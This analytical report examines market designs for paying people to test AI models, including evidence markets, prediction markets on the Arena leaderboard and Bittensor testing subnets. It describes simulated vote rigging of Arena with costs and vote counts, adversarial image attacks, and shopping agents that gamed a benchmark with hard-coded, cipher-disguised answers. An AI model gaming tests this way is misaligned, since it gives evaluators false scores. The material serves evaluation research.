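The design starts from Hanson's rule but lowers b whenever someone submits good evidence. A trader's payoff depends on the probability that they and the previous trader gave to the outcome that happens:

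payoff = new b × ln(new probability) − old b × ln(old probability)

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so multiplying it by a smaller b makes the result less negative, and the contributor keeps the difference. Suppose two models are at even odds, and a good question reduces b from $10,000 to $9,500. Someone who submits it and leaves the price unchanged earns $500 × 0.6931 = $347, whichever model wins. The average payment is highest when traders are least certain, so if one model is already a 90% favourite, the same question earns only $163 on average.

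These payments come out of the original subsidy. The sponsor's maximum loss is still the opening value of b times ln n, so with four models and an opening b of $10,000, the sponsor can lose at most $13,863, however many questions people submit.

Gensyn, where two of the paper's authors work, gives the example of a lawyer who has never placed a bet. The lawyer is paid for submitting a contract clause that one model misreads and another reads correctly, and then leaves. A flat bounty could pay for the clause too, but it wouldn't automatically pay more for a clause that separates the models better.

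Hossain and colleagues suggest scoring each question by the number of models that get it wrong divided by the number that get it right. With four models:

| Models that answer correctly | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 |

This is a sensible way to find the best model but a poor way to find dangers. A question that all four models fail earns nothing, and a question that only one model fails earns a ninth as much as one that only one model passes. The paper allows other scoring methods, and a safety evaluator would need to use one of them.

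### Settling by the questions themselves

No outside event will ever decide which model is best at reviewing contracts, so the market can also settle by the evidence it has collected. It closes after a set number of questions, K, and each model gets a score θ, the share of the questions it answered correctly. A weighted lottery then picks the winner:

chance that model i wins = e^(θᵢ/τ) ÷ (e^(θ₁/τ) + … + e^(θₙ/τ))

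The temperature τ controls how random the lottery is. Although the contest already has scores, deciding it by lottery limits what people can gain by hiding evidence. Someone who has bet on a model might otherwise hold back the questions it gets wrong.

The paper's first theorem says that withholding questions can change a trader's estimated chances of winning by at most (questions held) ÷ (τ × K), adding up the changes for all the models. For two models and a trader who holds five of the 100 questions, the trade-off looks like this:

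| Temperature | Chance the better model wins if scores are 60% and 40% | Chance it wins if scores are 100% and 0% | Most that withholding can change either model's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | Over 99.9% | 25 percentage points |
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 50.5% | 52.5% | 0.25 points |

The second theorem shows that when an outside event settles the market, traders do best by reporting their true beliefs and submitting all their evidence, as long as b stays positive and falls as the quality of the evidence rises. When the questions settle the market, the guarantee is approximate. A trader might still gain by withholding evidence, but the sponsor can make that gain as small as it likes by raising the temperature.

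That could take a very high temperature. With b = $10,000 and the same five questions, the paper's formula limits a trader's gain from withholding to $3,540, about half of the $6,931 subsidy, when the temperature is 1. At a temperature of 10 the limit falls to $219, but then even a perfect model has just a 52.5% chance of beating a useless one, and a trader who knew the scores in advance could expect to make only about $12 by betting. These limits are worst cases, and the real gains from withholding may be far smaller.

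Hossain and colleagues reply that the lottery only determines who gets paid, and that anyone who wants to know which model is better can look at the scores. That is a good answer, but it changes what the sponsor is buying. At high temperatures the prices carry almost no information, and nearly all the money goes to people who submit questions.

The other three theorems help make the market practical. One shows that traders can trade contracts through an automated market maker with the same incentives. Another shows that submitting evidence never costs the trader anything and earns more when the outcome is uncertain. The last deals with delays in checking evidence. The market charges each trader the highest price that could apply and later refunds the difference, so everyone pays in the end what they would have paid if the checks had been instant.

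When b falls, the market maker's price moves further towards the current favourite, even if the new evidence counts against that outcome. In the two-outcome example, reducing b from $10,000 to $9,500 moves a price of 90 cents to about 91 cents, and somebody then has to trade to correct it.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems assume that traders already have their evidence and that it cost them nothing. That may be true of a lawyer who remembers a difficult clause, but not of someone who spends a month attacking a model, and nothing in the design ensures that the payment covers that month of work. The theorems also cover only the withholding of evidence, so the limits above wouldn't apply to a trader who bet on one model and then wrote dozens of new questions that suit it.

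The market therefore depends on checking the questions. Other traders can't do this reliably because they have money at stake. Hossain and colleagues propose that an AI model accept or reject each submission, screening out wrong answers, duplicates and irrelevant material. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can put up money to bid for the right to challenge it. The same model then reconsiders after reading the challenger's written argument, and a challenger who fails to change the decision loses the money. Trading fees pay for the checks. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the AI judge is a single point of failure.

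*Evidence Markets* contains no experiment, so nobody has shown that such a market would collect better questions than a bounty or a contest. The closest live trial is Gensyn's Delphi, which began a test phase in December 2025. Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi* describes markets that used Hanson's rule and let people bet on which AI model would win a benchmark. Participants traded in test tokens and received nothing for submitting questions. Delphi has since become a general prediction market settled by a fixed AI model, and Gensyn told The Block that the test phase had "millions" in trading volume (*a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*). Because that volume was in test tokens, it is weak evidence that anyone would pay for evaluation.

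If an evidence market worked, it would produce a set of test questions that everyone could use. Traders need to see the questions while the market is open so they can update their bets, but developers can see them too and train their models on them. Nobody should publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons this way, so evidence markets suit ordinary comparisons of quality much better than tests for severe risks.

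### Contracts that pay when someone finds a flaw

The idea of using markets to pay for security testing is at least two decades old. The security economist Rainer Böhme spoke about it at a hacker conference in 2005 (*Vulnerability markets*). *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Böhme, 2006) compared several kinds of market for security flaws. One was the exploit derivative, a contract that pays if someone finds a defined flaw in a particular program by a certain date, with a matching contract that pays if nobody does.

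Exploit derivatives could attract money from people who want protection. Suppose a hospital would lose $1 million if someone found a serious flaw in its AI model this year, and the chance of that is 5%. A contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 6 cents. The hospital could buy a million contracts for $60,000 and get back $50,000 on average. It would therefore pay an average of $10,000 a year for protection, much as it would with insurance.

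That $10,000 helps pay for testing. Someone who has tested the model thoroughly and puts the chance of a flaw at 3% can expect to make $30,000 by selling the contracts to the hospital. A tester who finds a flaw can buy 10,000 contracts for about $600, report it and collect $10,000. Either way, the hospital pays for protection that only it receives. This avoids part of the free-rider problem, because its neighbours can see the price for free but can't collect on its contracts.

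Many organisations use the same software, so one flaw can cause losses at all of them at once. Holz (2008), writing on a security mailing list, called exploit derivatives interesting but named this monoculture and the resulting correlated losses as obstacles. If ten hospitals buy the same protection, a single flaw would leave sellers owing $10 million. To guarantee payment, they would have to lock up $9.4 million on top of the $600,000 they received. Their expected profit at the 5% estimate is $100,000, or about 1% of the money locked up, and few investors would accept that return for the risk.

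The price also depends on how hard people look for flaws. A contract that pays when someone finds a flaw will be cheap if the software is safe or if nobody is testing it.

### A sponsor and someone to settle the bets

Without hospitals or other buyers of protection, an open market still needs a sponsor to subsidize it. The sponsor gets little it can sell, because traders need to see the price and everyone else can usually see it too. The sponsor that spends up to $793,147 on 100 forecasts therefore gives them away. It also has to renew the subsidy whenever a new model makes the old questions obsolete.

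The market also needs a trustworthy resolution source, which is the test, jury or event that decides who gets paid. Traders forecast whatever that source will report, including its mistakes. Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding jurors' identities during trading so that traders can't adjust for a particular juror's known biases, but this doesn't address a bias that all the jurors share.

When the question concerns an unreleased model or a company's internal safeguards, the resolution source also needs the developer's permission. A developer that expected a bad result could refuse, and the market would have to cancel its trades. If only confident developers agree to testing, the prices will make AI systems look safer than they are. A sponsor can avoid this problem and the cost of an official evaluation by settling bets with a public leaderboard, but traders then have a financial reason to interfere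 with it.

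## Can prediction markets on AI systems be manipulated?

People already bet on AI leaderboards. The best-known questions ask which company's model will lead Arena's public ranking, which is based on visitors' votes.

### Betting on the Arena leaderboard

One contract on the prediction market Polymarket depended on which company owned the model with the highest Arena score at noon Eastern time on 30 November 2025. It used the score without style control, Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Ties would go to the company whose name came first alphabetically. Polymarket Explorer, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records, lists 1,302 traders and $514,000 in trades for the contract.

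Other questions attract much less money. The figures for the 2026 markets may not be final, because people can keep trading until a market closes.

| Question | Volume | Traders | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which company leads on 30 November 2025? (one contract) | $514,000 | 1,302 | $0 |
| Which model leads on 20 June 2026? | $8,000 | 105 | $37 |
| Will any model reach a stated score by the end of 2026? | $89,000 | 378 | $16 |
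| How high will xAI's next model score? | $28,000 | 142 | $167 |

Some of these markets are much bigger. A contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026 had $1.9 million in volume.

None of this money seems to reach evaluators. The settlement rules provide no payment to Arena or its voters, although Arena has to defend its ranking against people who could profit from changing it. Even if Polymarket gave away all the fees from the four markets in the table, the total would be $220, about a quarter of what it typically costs to test one AI agent on eight benchmarks.

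Volume can also exaggerate how much money is at stake. In the November market, someone bought 35,000 contracts at a tenth of a cent each, for $35 in total. A site that counts every contract as $1 would record $35,000 in volume. Polymarket counted this way during the 2024 American election, according to research reported in *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning* (Schwartz, 2024). Polymarket reported $2.7 billion in volume on the presidential race, but one research firm found only about $1.75 billion in actual transactions.

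Another firm estimated that about a third of the volume in the presidential market was wash trading, in which people buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly to make a market look busy. Traders may have hoped that Polymarket would later reward active users with a new cryptocurrency. A sponsor that paid AI prediction markets according to their volume would also create an incentive for wash trading.

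### Moving the price

A developer might want the public to think that traders expect its model to pass a safety test. It could buy enough contracts to raise the price, and treat any loss as an advertising cost.

Early laboratory evidence suggested that manipulating prices wouldn't work. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, participants traded an asset after receiving incomplete clues about its value. The researchers paid some of them extra for raising the price. These manipulators made higher offers, but the other traders allowed for the bias when deciding which trades to accept, and prices stayed about as accurate as before.

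Manipulation may even attract people with better information. In the market from the previous section, a sponsor subsidises an automated market maker with b = $10,000. If a contract there is worth 50 cents and a manipulator pushes its price to 90 cents, the manipulator can expect to lose $5,108, and whoever brings the price back to 50 cents can expect to gain the same amount. That is enough to pay for a $1,000 test of the model.

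*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) develops a general version of this argument. In its model, traders adjust for the direction in which they expect the manipulator to push prices. If they are unsure how far the manipulator wants to move them, prices contain more errors that informed people can profit from. This gives more people a reason to become informed, which can make prices more accurate on average.

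The reward for correcting a small manipulation is much smaller. If the manipulator raises the price from 50 to 55 cents, a trader who corrects it earns only about $50, so nobody will pay for a $1,000 test to do it.

This may help explain the results of a field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. The researchers placed bets on Manifold, a site where people traded in a virtual currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, many of them about AI, they randomly chose to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 points or do nothing. They then compared the markets they had pushed up with those they had pushed down.

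| Time after the bet | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi explain that traders partly learn from the price itself. When it rises, some assume the buyer knew something and revise their own beliefs instead of betting against the change.

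Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. After a week, they had returned 33% of the way in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the rest. An outside forecast gives traders something to rely on besides the price. Prices had returned 47% of the way after a week when the forecasting site Metaculus also covered the question and 23% when it didn't, although that difference was only weakly significant.

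Real money didn't prevent manipulation either. In a follow-up with 110 markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars, the researchers moved prices by 4 points. Prices in the two groups still differed on every day they measured, though the gap shrank, perhaps faster than in the main experiment. The bets cost $15.72 on average.

The Manifold markets had an average of 27 traders when the experiment began, far fewer than the AI markets on Polymarket. That should make Polymarket's prices harder to move. But Rasooly and Rozzi also predict, though they haven't tested it, that a price change of the same size could last longer in a very large market, because it costs more to reverse and a bigger bet looks more like it came from someone with good information.

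Better-funded manipulators can do more damage. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found in a laboratory experiment that well-funded manipulators could make prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them. Porter also worked on the more reassuring 2006 experiment, so the results probably differ because the experimental conditions did. Informed traders can correct a price only if they have enough money to outbid the manipulator, and a market on an obscure safety test may have few such traders.

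People who suspect manipulation may also stop trusting an accurate price. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), suspicion of manipulation led decision-makers to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market. A regulator that suspected a developer of buying contracts on its own model might likewise ignore an accurate warning from the market.

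### Moving the outcome

Traders who push a price away from its true value usually lose money, but those who can change the result make money. Other traders can't correct them because the contract pays on the false result.

People have manipulated other prediction markets. 虎嗅网's *“特朗普今天会不会扭两下”，是一道价值59万美元的选择题* (2026) describes how someone made more than $1 million by altering an American think tank's map of the war in Ukraine, which a market used to settle bets. Other bettors tampered with a weather sensor and threatened a journalist to get a story changed.

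Two research groups have studied whether false votes could change Arena's ranking. Both ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes rather than on the real leaderboard. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that moving the second-placed model into first place took 696 false votes, and moving the fifth-placed model there took 3,127. Because Arena chooses which models a visitor sees, an attacker would need about 45,000 interactions to cast those 696 votes.

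In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient strategy that could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of false votes. In one simulation, a model rose 15 places. Both groups warned Arena in the summer or autumn of 2024, before publishing.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attack would cost about $440 if Arena had no defences. Arena already limited how often people could vote and looked for bots and suspicious users, and it was adding logins and further checks. It said at the time that it knew of no attempts to rig the ranking. The paper suggests that ignoring votes on repeated questions would add about $2.20 per interaction to the attacker's cost, or $99,000 for the 45,000 interactions in its example. This defence would work less well against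 a developer promoting its own model, because the developer can recognise that model's answers more easily.

A developer can also improve its ranking without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 models on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Developers could choose which results to publish, so they could withhold unlucky scores and put a lucky one on the leaderboard.

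If a developer enters 27 identical models and each score has a margin of error of 27 points at 95% confidence, luck alone will put the highest score about 28 points above the models' true level on average. More votes would eventually reduce the error, but a prediction market may pay out before then. In practice the 27 models would differ, and some of the gain would come from choosing one that voters really preferred.

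Access to Arena's data gives developers another advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's comparison data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. In an experiment, training a model on more Arena data raised its success rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. This suggests a developer can improve its ranking by learning what Arena's voters like, without making its models much better at anything else.

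Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. They disclosed this and said their experience of submitting models had prompted the research. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena thanked them and promised improvements but rejected many of the conclusions. It said that any developer could submit as many private versions as it had capacity to test, and that large companies simply submitted more. It also said the study had left out margins of error. In one example, the same model had scored 1,069 and 1,054, a difference well within the expected noise.

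That is a fair answer to the claim that identical models received substantially different scores, but it doesn't address the problem of selection, because a developer who can choose among several scores benefits from this kind of noise.

Arena has since clarified its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, a score published before a model's release counts as preliminary. The developer must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score and give Arena access for at least 30 days. But developers can still withdraw private versions. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time.

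A prediction market can avoid false votes by basing its payouts on a benchmark that doesn't use votes. A contract on Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, will pay according to which company leads LiveBench's coding ranking on the last day of 2026. LiveBench scores models on programming tasks and regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't simply memorise the answers, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Developers could still train their models for this kind of task.

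The LiveBench contract has a different weakness. It covers only nine companies and pays nothing on any of them if another company leads. In August, a panel of eight experts put the chance of that at 9.5%. Traders have to account for rules like this as well as forecast the quality of the models.

### Trading on inside information

Employees of AI companies often know a model's release date before the public does. They may also know its Arena score, because developers see the results of private tests. They can bet on either without manipulating anything.

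In December 2025 several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, The Information reported. Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that another account made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would release Gemini 3. The same account then won 22 of 23 bets on Google's list of the year's top searches, for a profit of $1.15 million. Nobody has publicly established who owned the account or where its information came from.

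A long winning streak is much better evidence of inside knowledge than a single winning bet. If 1,000 people each make three unrelated bets with a 10% chance of success, on average one of them will win all three by luck. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* (Abrams, 2026) examined a trader whose winning bets on the American Senate had raised suspicion, and found the trader's wider record suggested other explanations. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) studied 12,355 Polymarket accounts that had bet on unlikely events and classed 556 of them as potential insiders. It identified 152 suspicious accounts in markets on military action.

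The first prosecutions for insider betting on prediction markets have involved military secrets. In February 2026, Israel indicted two people on charges of using classified information to bet on its war with Iran. In April, American prosecutors charged a soldier who took part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and had allegedly turned about $32,000 into $400,000 by betting on it.

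The law is less clear for employees of AI companies. Dubach explains that the American regulator of these markets prohibits trading on confidential information, but has to show that the trader broke an existing duty. An employee who has promised to keep a release date secret probably has such a duty, but someone who overhears the date in a restaurant probably doesn't.

Companies and trading platforms have their own rules. The Information reported that by late 2025 more technology companies were making sure their bans on insider trading covered prediction markets. Kalshi bans insider trading, checks its customers' identities and had carried out over 200 investigations in the year to February 2026. At that time Polymarket's international site didn't check identities, and its terms didn't specifically mention insider trading.

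Some supporters of prediction markets would prefer to let insiders trade, because the markets are meant to collect information and insiders have the best information, which makes prices more accurate. An employee who knows that an unreleased model is dangerous might be unwilling to speak publicly but willing to place an anonymous bet, and everyone else would then see the warning in the price.

The main objection is that insiders drive away the people they trade with. Dubach quotes the economist Eric Zitzewitz, who says prediction markets "require loads of uninformed investors to function". Those investors' losses pay for other people's research. If they expect to trade against someone who already knows the answer, they will leave, and professional trading firms will either leave too or offer worse prices.

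A subsidy can keep the market open, but insiders may take that too. In the example with b = $10,000, an employee who already knows that the model will fail can buy until the price rises from 50 to 99 cents and make $6,831 of the $6,931 subsidy, leaving about $100 for everyone else. The sponsor gets an accurate price, but almost none of its subsidy pays for independent testing.

Insider trading could discourage outside testers, which is a stronger objection than unfairness in a market meant to fund evaluation. Testers need to know that their work will earn something, but an employee can take the reward at any moment without doing any work. A ban on insiders needn't stop outsiders from trading on their own discoveries. The financial writer Matt Levine, whom Dubach discusses, argues that insider trading is wrong because it uses information belonging to someone else. By that standard, testers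 could trade on flaws they found themselves unless they had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer.

### When a bet becomes a reward for causing harm

A bet on a flaw can work like a bounty. In the previous section's hospital example, a tester who finds a flaw and buys 10,000 contracts at 6 cents makes $9,400 by reporting it. The flaw was already there, and the hospital can now have it fixed.

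An engineer who can secretly add a flaw to the model could make the same $9,400. So could an attacker, if the contract pays when the model injures a patient instead of when someone reports a flaw. In general, for someone who can make the event happen:

profit from causing the event = contracts × (1 − price) − cost of causing it

The danger therefore depends on how many contracts a person can hold and how much it costs to change the outcome. The estimates above give the following break-even points for a contract priced at 5 cents on the model ranked second in Arena's ranking.

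| Cost of rigging the vote | Contracts needed to break even | Cost of the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| $440 (no defences) | 464 | $23 |
| $99,000 (repeated questions ignored) | 104,211 | $5,211 |

Buying 104,211 contracts would raise the price, so the bet would cost more than $5,211, and the attacker might still fail. But $5,211 is only about 1% of the volume in the November 2025 market. Defences that are adequate for a leaderboard nobody bets on may not be enough once a popular market depends on it.

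A sponsor can partly control the reward for cheating. In the subsidised market above, someone who bribed the laboratory to report a problem could take at most $6,931 from the market maker if the price were still 50 cents. But if other traders had correctly concluded that the model was safe and pushed the price down to 10 cents, the cheat could buy until the price reached 99 cents and make $22,925. A false result is most profitable when traders are most confident of the true one, so the laboratory has to be able to resist a much larger bribe than the subsidy suggests.

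Contracts on AI flaws are safer if they pay for a confirmed report of a flaw in a fixed version of a model that was released before trading began. That way, nobody can profit by adding a flaw later, and a tester can profit without injuring anyone. The market should also exclude people who can influence the official result.

Limiting each person's holdings would also help, but too low a limit would stop honest testers from recovering their costs. A limit of 25,000 contracts would allow the pharmacist in the previous section to buy her 21,972. It would also cap a cheat's winnings at $25,000, if the platform checked identities well enough to stop one person from trading through several accounts.

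## Do token rewards pay for good testing?

A prediction market needs either a sponsor or traders willing to lose money. A cryptocurrency network can pay testers without either by creating new tokens at existing holders' expense, a process called token emission.

Bittensor is the largest network that pays for AI work this way. Its main token, TAO, had a market value of about $2.4 billion in May 2026, according to Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* (2026). The new tokens it issues are worth roughly $300 million a year, far more than the budget of any bounty or prize described so far. Most of that supports other AI work, such as running models for customers, but a few parts of the network pay people to test AI.

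### How Bittensor divides the rewards

Bittensor has 128 subnets, each a continuous contest for one kind of work. A subnet can have up to 256 participants (Maymin, *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, 2026). Miners do the work, validators score it, and the subnet's owner writes the rules.

Subnets normally pay out about every 72 minutes. Under the split described in Bittensor's *Emission*, miners share 41% of the reward, validators and the people who back them share another 41%, and the owner takes 18%. The network therefore spends as much on checking the work as on the work. Several bounties closed in 2026 because they couldn't keep up with checking reports, so this funding for checking is an advantage, at least in theory.

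Participants are mostly paid in the subnet's own token. The network adds new TAO to a trading pool where people can exchange that token for TAO. A miner who has to pay for computing in dollars sells the subnet token for TAO and then sells the TAO. The dollars come from people who buy tokens.

### How validators' scores become pay

A validator's influence depends on its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have locked up. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, set out the calculation, which Bittensor calls Yuma Consensus. For each miner, the network finds a ceiling, which is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support. It cuts any score above the ceiling down to that level, then adds up the scores:

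miner's total = sum of (validator's share of stake × its score after the cut)

A miner's pay is its total divided by the totals of all miners in the subnet.

Suppose three validators hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the stake, and they give miner A scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Only 40% of the stake supports a score of 0.8, so the ceiling is 0.2 and miner A ends up with 0.2. Now suppose they hold the opposite view of miner B.

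| | Miner A | Miner B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the validator with 60% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score from the validator with 25% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Score from the validator with 15% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary average, weighted by stake | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Total after the cut | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Share of miners' pay | 26% | 74% |

Two of the three validators rate miner A four times as good as miner B, but miner B earns almost three times as much. An ordinary weighted average would give miner A 44% of the pay.

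The ceiling is designed to stop a minority from inflating a friend's score, and it does that well, but it offers no protection when the majority holder is careless or dishonest.

Validators also lose money by disagreeing with the majority. In this example, the formulas in Lui and Sun give the validator with 60% of the stake between 70% and 79% of the validators' pay, depending on how heavily the subnet penalises scores above the ceiling. This calculation leaves out an adjustment that smooths rewards over time. The result is awkward for AI evaluation, because a validator that notices a serious flaw before anyone else will earn less until the others agree.

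### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun examined nearly 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets active at the time, covering March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held enough stake to form a majority.

These percentages may exaggerate the problem because some subnets had more than 10,000 wallets over the two years, many of which must have left. But the results were similar in daily snapshots, where 1% to 2% of wallets were usually enough for a majority, or about three to five in a subnet with 256 participants.

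The study also measured the correlations between stake, performance and reward. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together in a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
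| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |

Lui and Sun conclude that rewards follow stake much more than quality. That is clearly true of validators, whose pay depends on stake by design. It is less certain for miners, because the formula for their pay does not include their own stake. Successful miners who keep their earnings as stake would have both high stake and high rewards, which could explain much of the correlation.

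The measure of performance is also weak. For miners, it is a "trust" score that reflects how far validators agree about them, so it can't detect good work that validators missed. The study provides convincing evidence of concentration but doesn't show how much good work went unpaid. Both authors worked for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and may have had an interest in finding fault with a larger rival.

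They propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20%. However, a large holder could avoid the cap by spreading tokens over many wallets, a form of Sybil attack (one person posing as many).

These figures end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor gave each subnet its own token and changed how it divides money between subnets. Later evidence suggests that ownership is still concentrated. *Bittensor and TAO* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that the Gini coefficient of stake within subnets is often 0.95 or higher, on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one holder has everything. Gaspar found that, for many subnet tokens, the 20 to 50 largest holders own most of the supply. Neither source measures whether better work now earns more.

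### Subnets that test AI

Trishool pays miners for prompts that expose bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception, flattery or power-seeking. Validators run the prompts using Petri, an automated testing agent. Another subnet, Aurelius, pays miners to collect harmful or mistaken answers, which several validators score against shared criteria. According to TAO Daily's *Difference Between Trishool (SN23) and Aurelius (SN37)*, Trishool produces stress-test results and Aurelius produces a dataset of failures that developers could use to improve their models. The article names no developer that has bought either.

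Perturb pays for attacks on image recognition. A validator chooses a photo that an AI model labels correctly, such as a picture of a dog. Miners make tiny changes to the pixels so that the model mislabels it. Smaller changes and faster answers score higher. Under the published design, the top three miners receive 50%, 30% and 10% of the miners' reward.

Finding attacks on a model suits a token network because finding a good one takes computing power, while a validator can check it by running the model once. In *Perturb (SN26)*, mono credits the subnet for this but says it has "almost no network yet". Perturb plans to sell a dataset of attacks, as well as certificates that a model has been tested, but mono thinks versions worth selling are still some way off. The subnet tests only EfficientNet-B5, a model from 2019, and a certificate for a model that old wouldn't reassure a serious buyer.

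These subnets have an important advantage over developers' own bounties. They can test a publicly downloadable model without the developer's approval, and the developer can't stop them from publishing the result. But token rewards don't give them access to unreleased models or internal safeguards.

### When miners learn the test

ORO is a subnet that pays for AI shopping agents. Miners submit agents, validators give them shopping tasks, and the best agent earns the reward. In *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*, Schilbe reports that within weeks of the launch, the leading agents scored above 90% by recognising the test questions and returning product numbers their makers had stored in the code, instead of shopping. Some gave only the word "Processing" where they were supposed to explain their reasoning.

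ORO began scanning for stored answers, so miners disguised them with simple ciphers. Scanning alone couldn't solve the problem because the questions and the code were both public.

ORO now runs two rounds a day. In the first, agents answer public questions, and those that reach about 90% of the last winner's score advance to the second, where they answer questions nobody has seen. A separate AI model also reviews each agent's reasoning and lowers its score if the agent doesn't seem to have worked out the answers.

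Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents that did well on public questions also did well on hidden ones. This is encouraging, but the report comes from ORO itself, covers very few races and gives no detailed scores. ORO also removed some cheats during the races, which would make the remaining agents look more consistent.

Hidden questions are expensive to maintain because they become public after one use. If every daily race needs 30 new ones, ORO must produce about 11,000 a year. Software can generate shopping tasks fairly easily, but fresh tests for deception or dangerous knowledge would cost much more. Someone also has to keep the questions secret, including from validators who might pass them to miners.

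Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if the scoring formula rewards the wrong thing. Capcomp, a subnet that began in August 2026, pays miners to find the best combination of add-ons for an open language model. Its tests use 1,350 secret questions. *Capcomp pays for terseness, not capability* (2026), an unsigned audit, found that the number of words a model used accounted for 56% of the differences between miners' final grades, although it was supposed to carry only about 14% of the weight.

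This happened because the entries were about equally good at the tasks, but their answers varied much more in length. A miner could gain more by shortening answers by 10% than by moving from tenth place to first in any other way. In one day's contest, only 0.005 points separated the ten paid entries, less than the estimated random error of about 0.007 in a single entry's grade. First place still received 90% of the miners' reward and second place 5%. The entries answered the same questions, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise, but luck could easily have changed the order.

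The audit is anonymous, but its author reproduced the winner's published grade to six decimal places and explained how others could repeat the calculation. It also found that Capcomp's owner held 89.6% of the stake behind active validators. The only other validator to submit scores gave exactly the same ones, which indicates that both relied on the owner's test results. Both validators can check the owner's arithmetic and re-score a sample, but neither appears to run the full tests independently. In practice, the 41% of its reward that Capcomp sets aside for validation pays for one set of test results.

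### Emission and outside revenue

In December 2025, Bittensor halved the rate at which it creates TAO, from 7,200 to 3,600 tokens a day, as reported in The Block's *DCG subsidiary Yuma highlights subnet development in 'State of Bittensor' report* (2026). At a spring 2026 price of $246, annual emission was worth:

3,600 × 365 × $246 ≈ $323 million

*Bittensor and TAO* divides this by the standard split, which gives miners and validators about $132 million each and owners $58 million. These figures are less precise than they look, because the new TAO goes into trading pools rather than directly to participants. If too many miners sell their subnet tokens at once, they drive down the price and receive less.

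Outside revenue is money from customers who want the work itself. Estimates of it differ enormously.

| Estimate of annual revenue | What it counts | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million to $15 million | Payments from customers | The most relevant figure, but with a wide range |
| $17 million | Fees for registering subnets and making transactions | Plausible, but Bittensor's own users pay it |
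| $170 million | A reported $43 million quarter multiplied by four | No published method |

The lowest estimate comes from *Bittensor and TAO*, which draws on work by the research firm Pine Analytics. The low end of that estimate may be too low, because the same post reports a projection of $10.4 million a year for one subnet, Targon, which sells private computing. If that projection is right, Targon alone earns more than three times that low end, which is meant to cover the whole network.

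Gaspar gives the $17 million figure, citing the data firm Artemis. Gaspar owns a company that sells Bittensor data, and discloses that the company would benefit from more interest in the network. The number may well be accurate, but registration fees come from people hoping to earn tokens, so they don't measure demand for AI testing.

*Bittensor and TAO* treats the $170 million figure as unverified because its author couldn't find the original source or reconcile the figure with those for individual subnets. Even if the figure were correct, emission would be almost twice revenue. At the post's preferred estimate, emission is 22 to 108 times revenue. By comparison, Arena's $100 million a year in sales comes from paying customers.

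TAO's price has changed a lot since the spring. Bevah's *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today* (2026) puts it at $264.83 on 7 September. openPR's *Bittensor Price Prediction* (2026), a press release promoting another cryptocurrency, puts it near $306 at the start of October and around $232 on 2 November. At those last two prices, emission would be worth $402 million and $305 million a year. The annual budget therefore fell by almost $100 million in about a month, although the need for testing had not changed.

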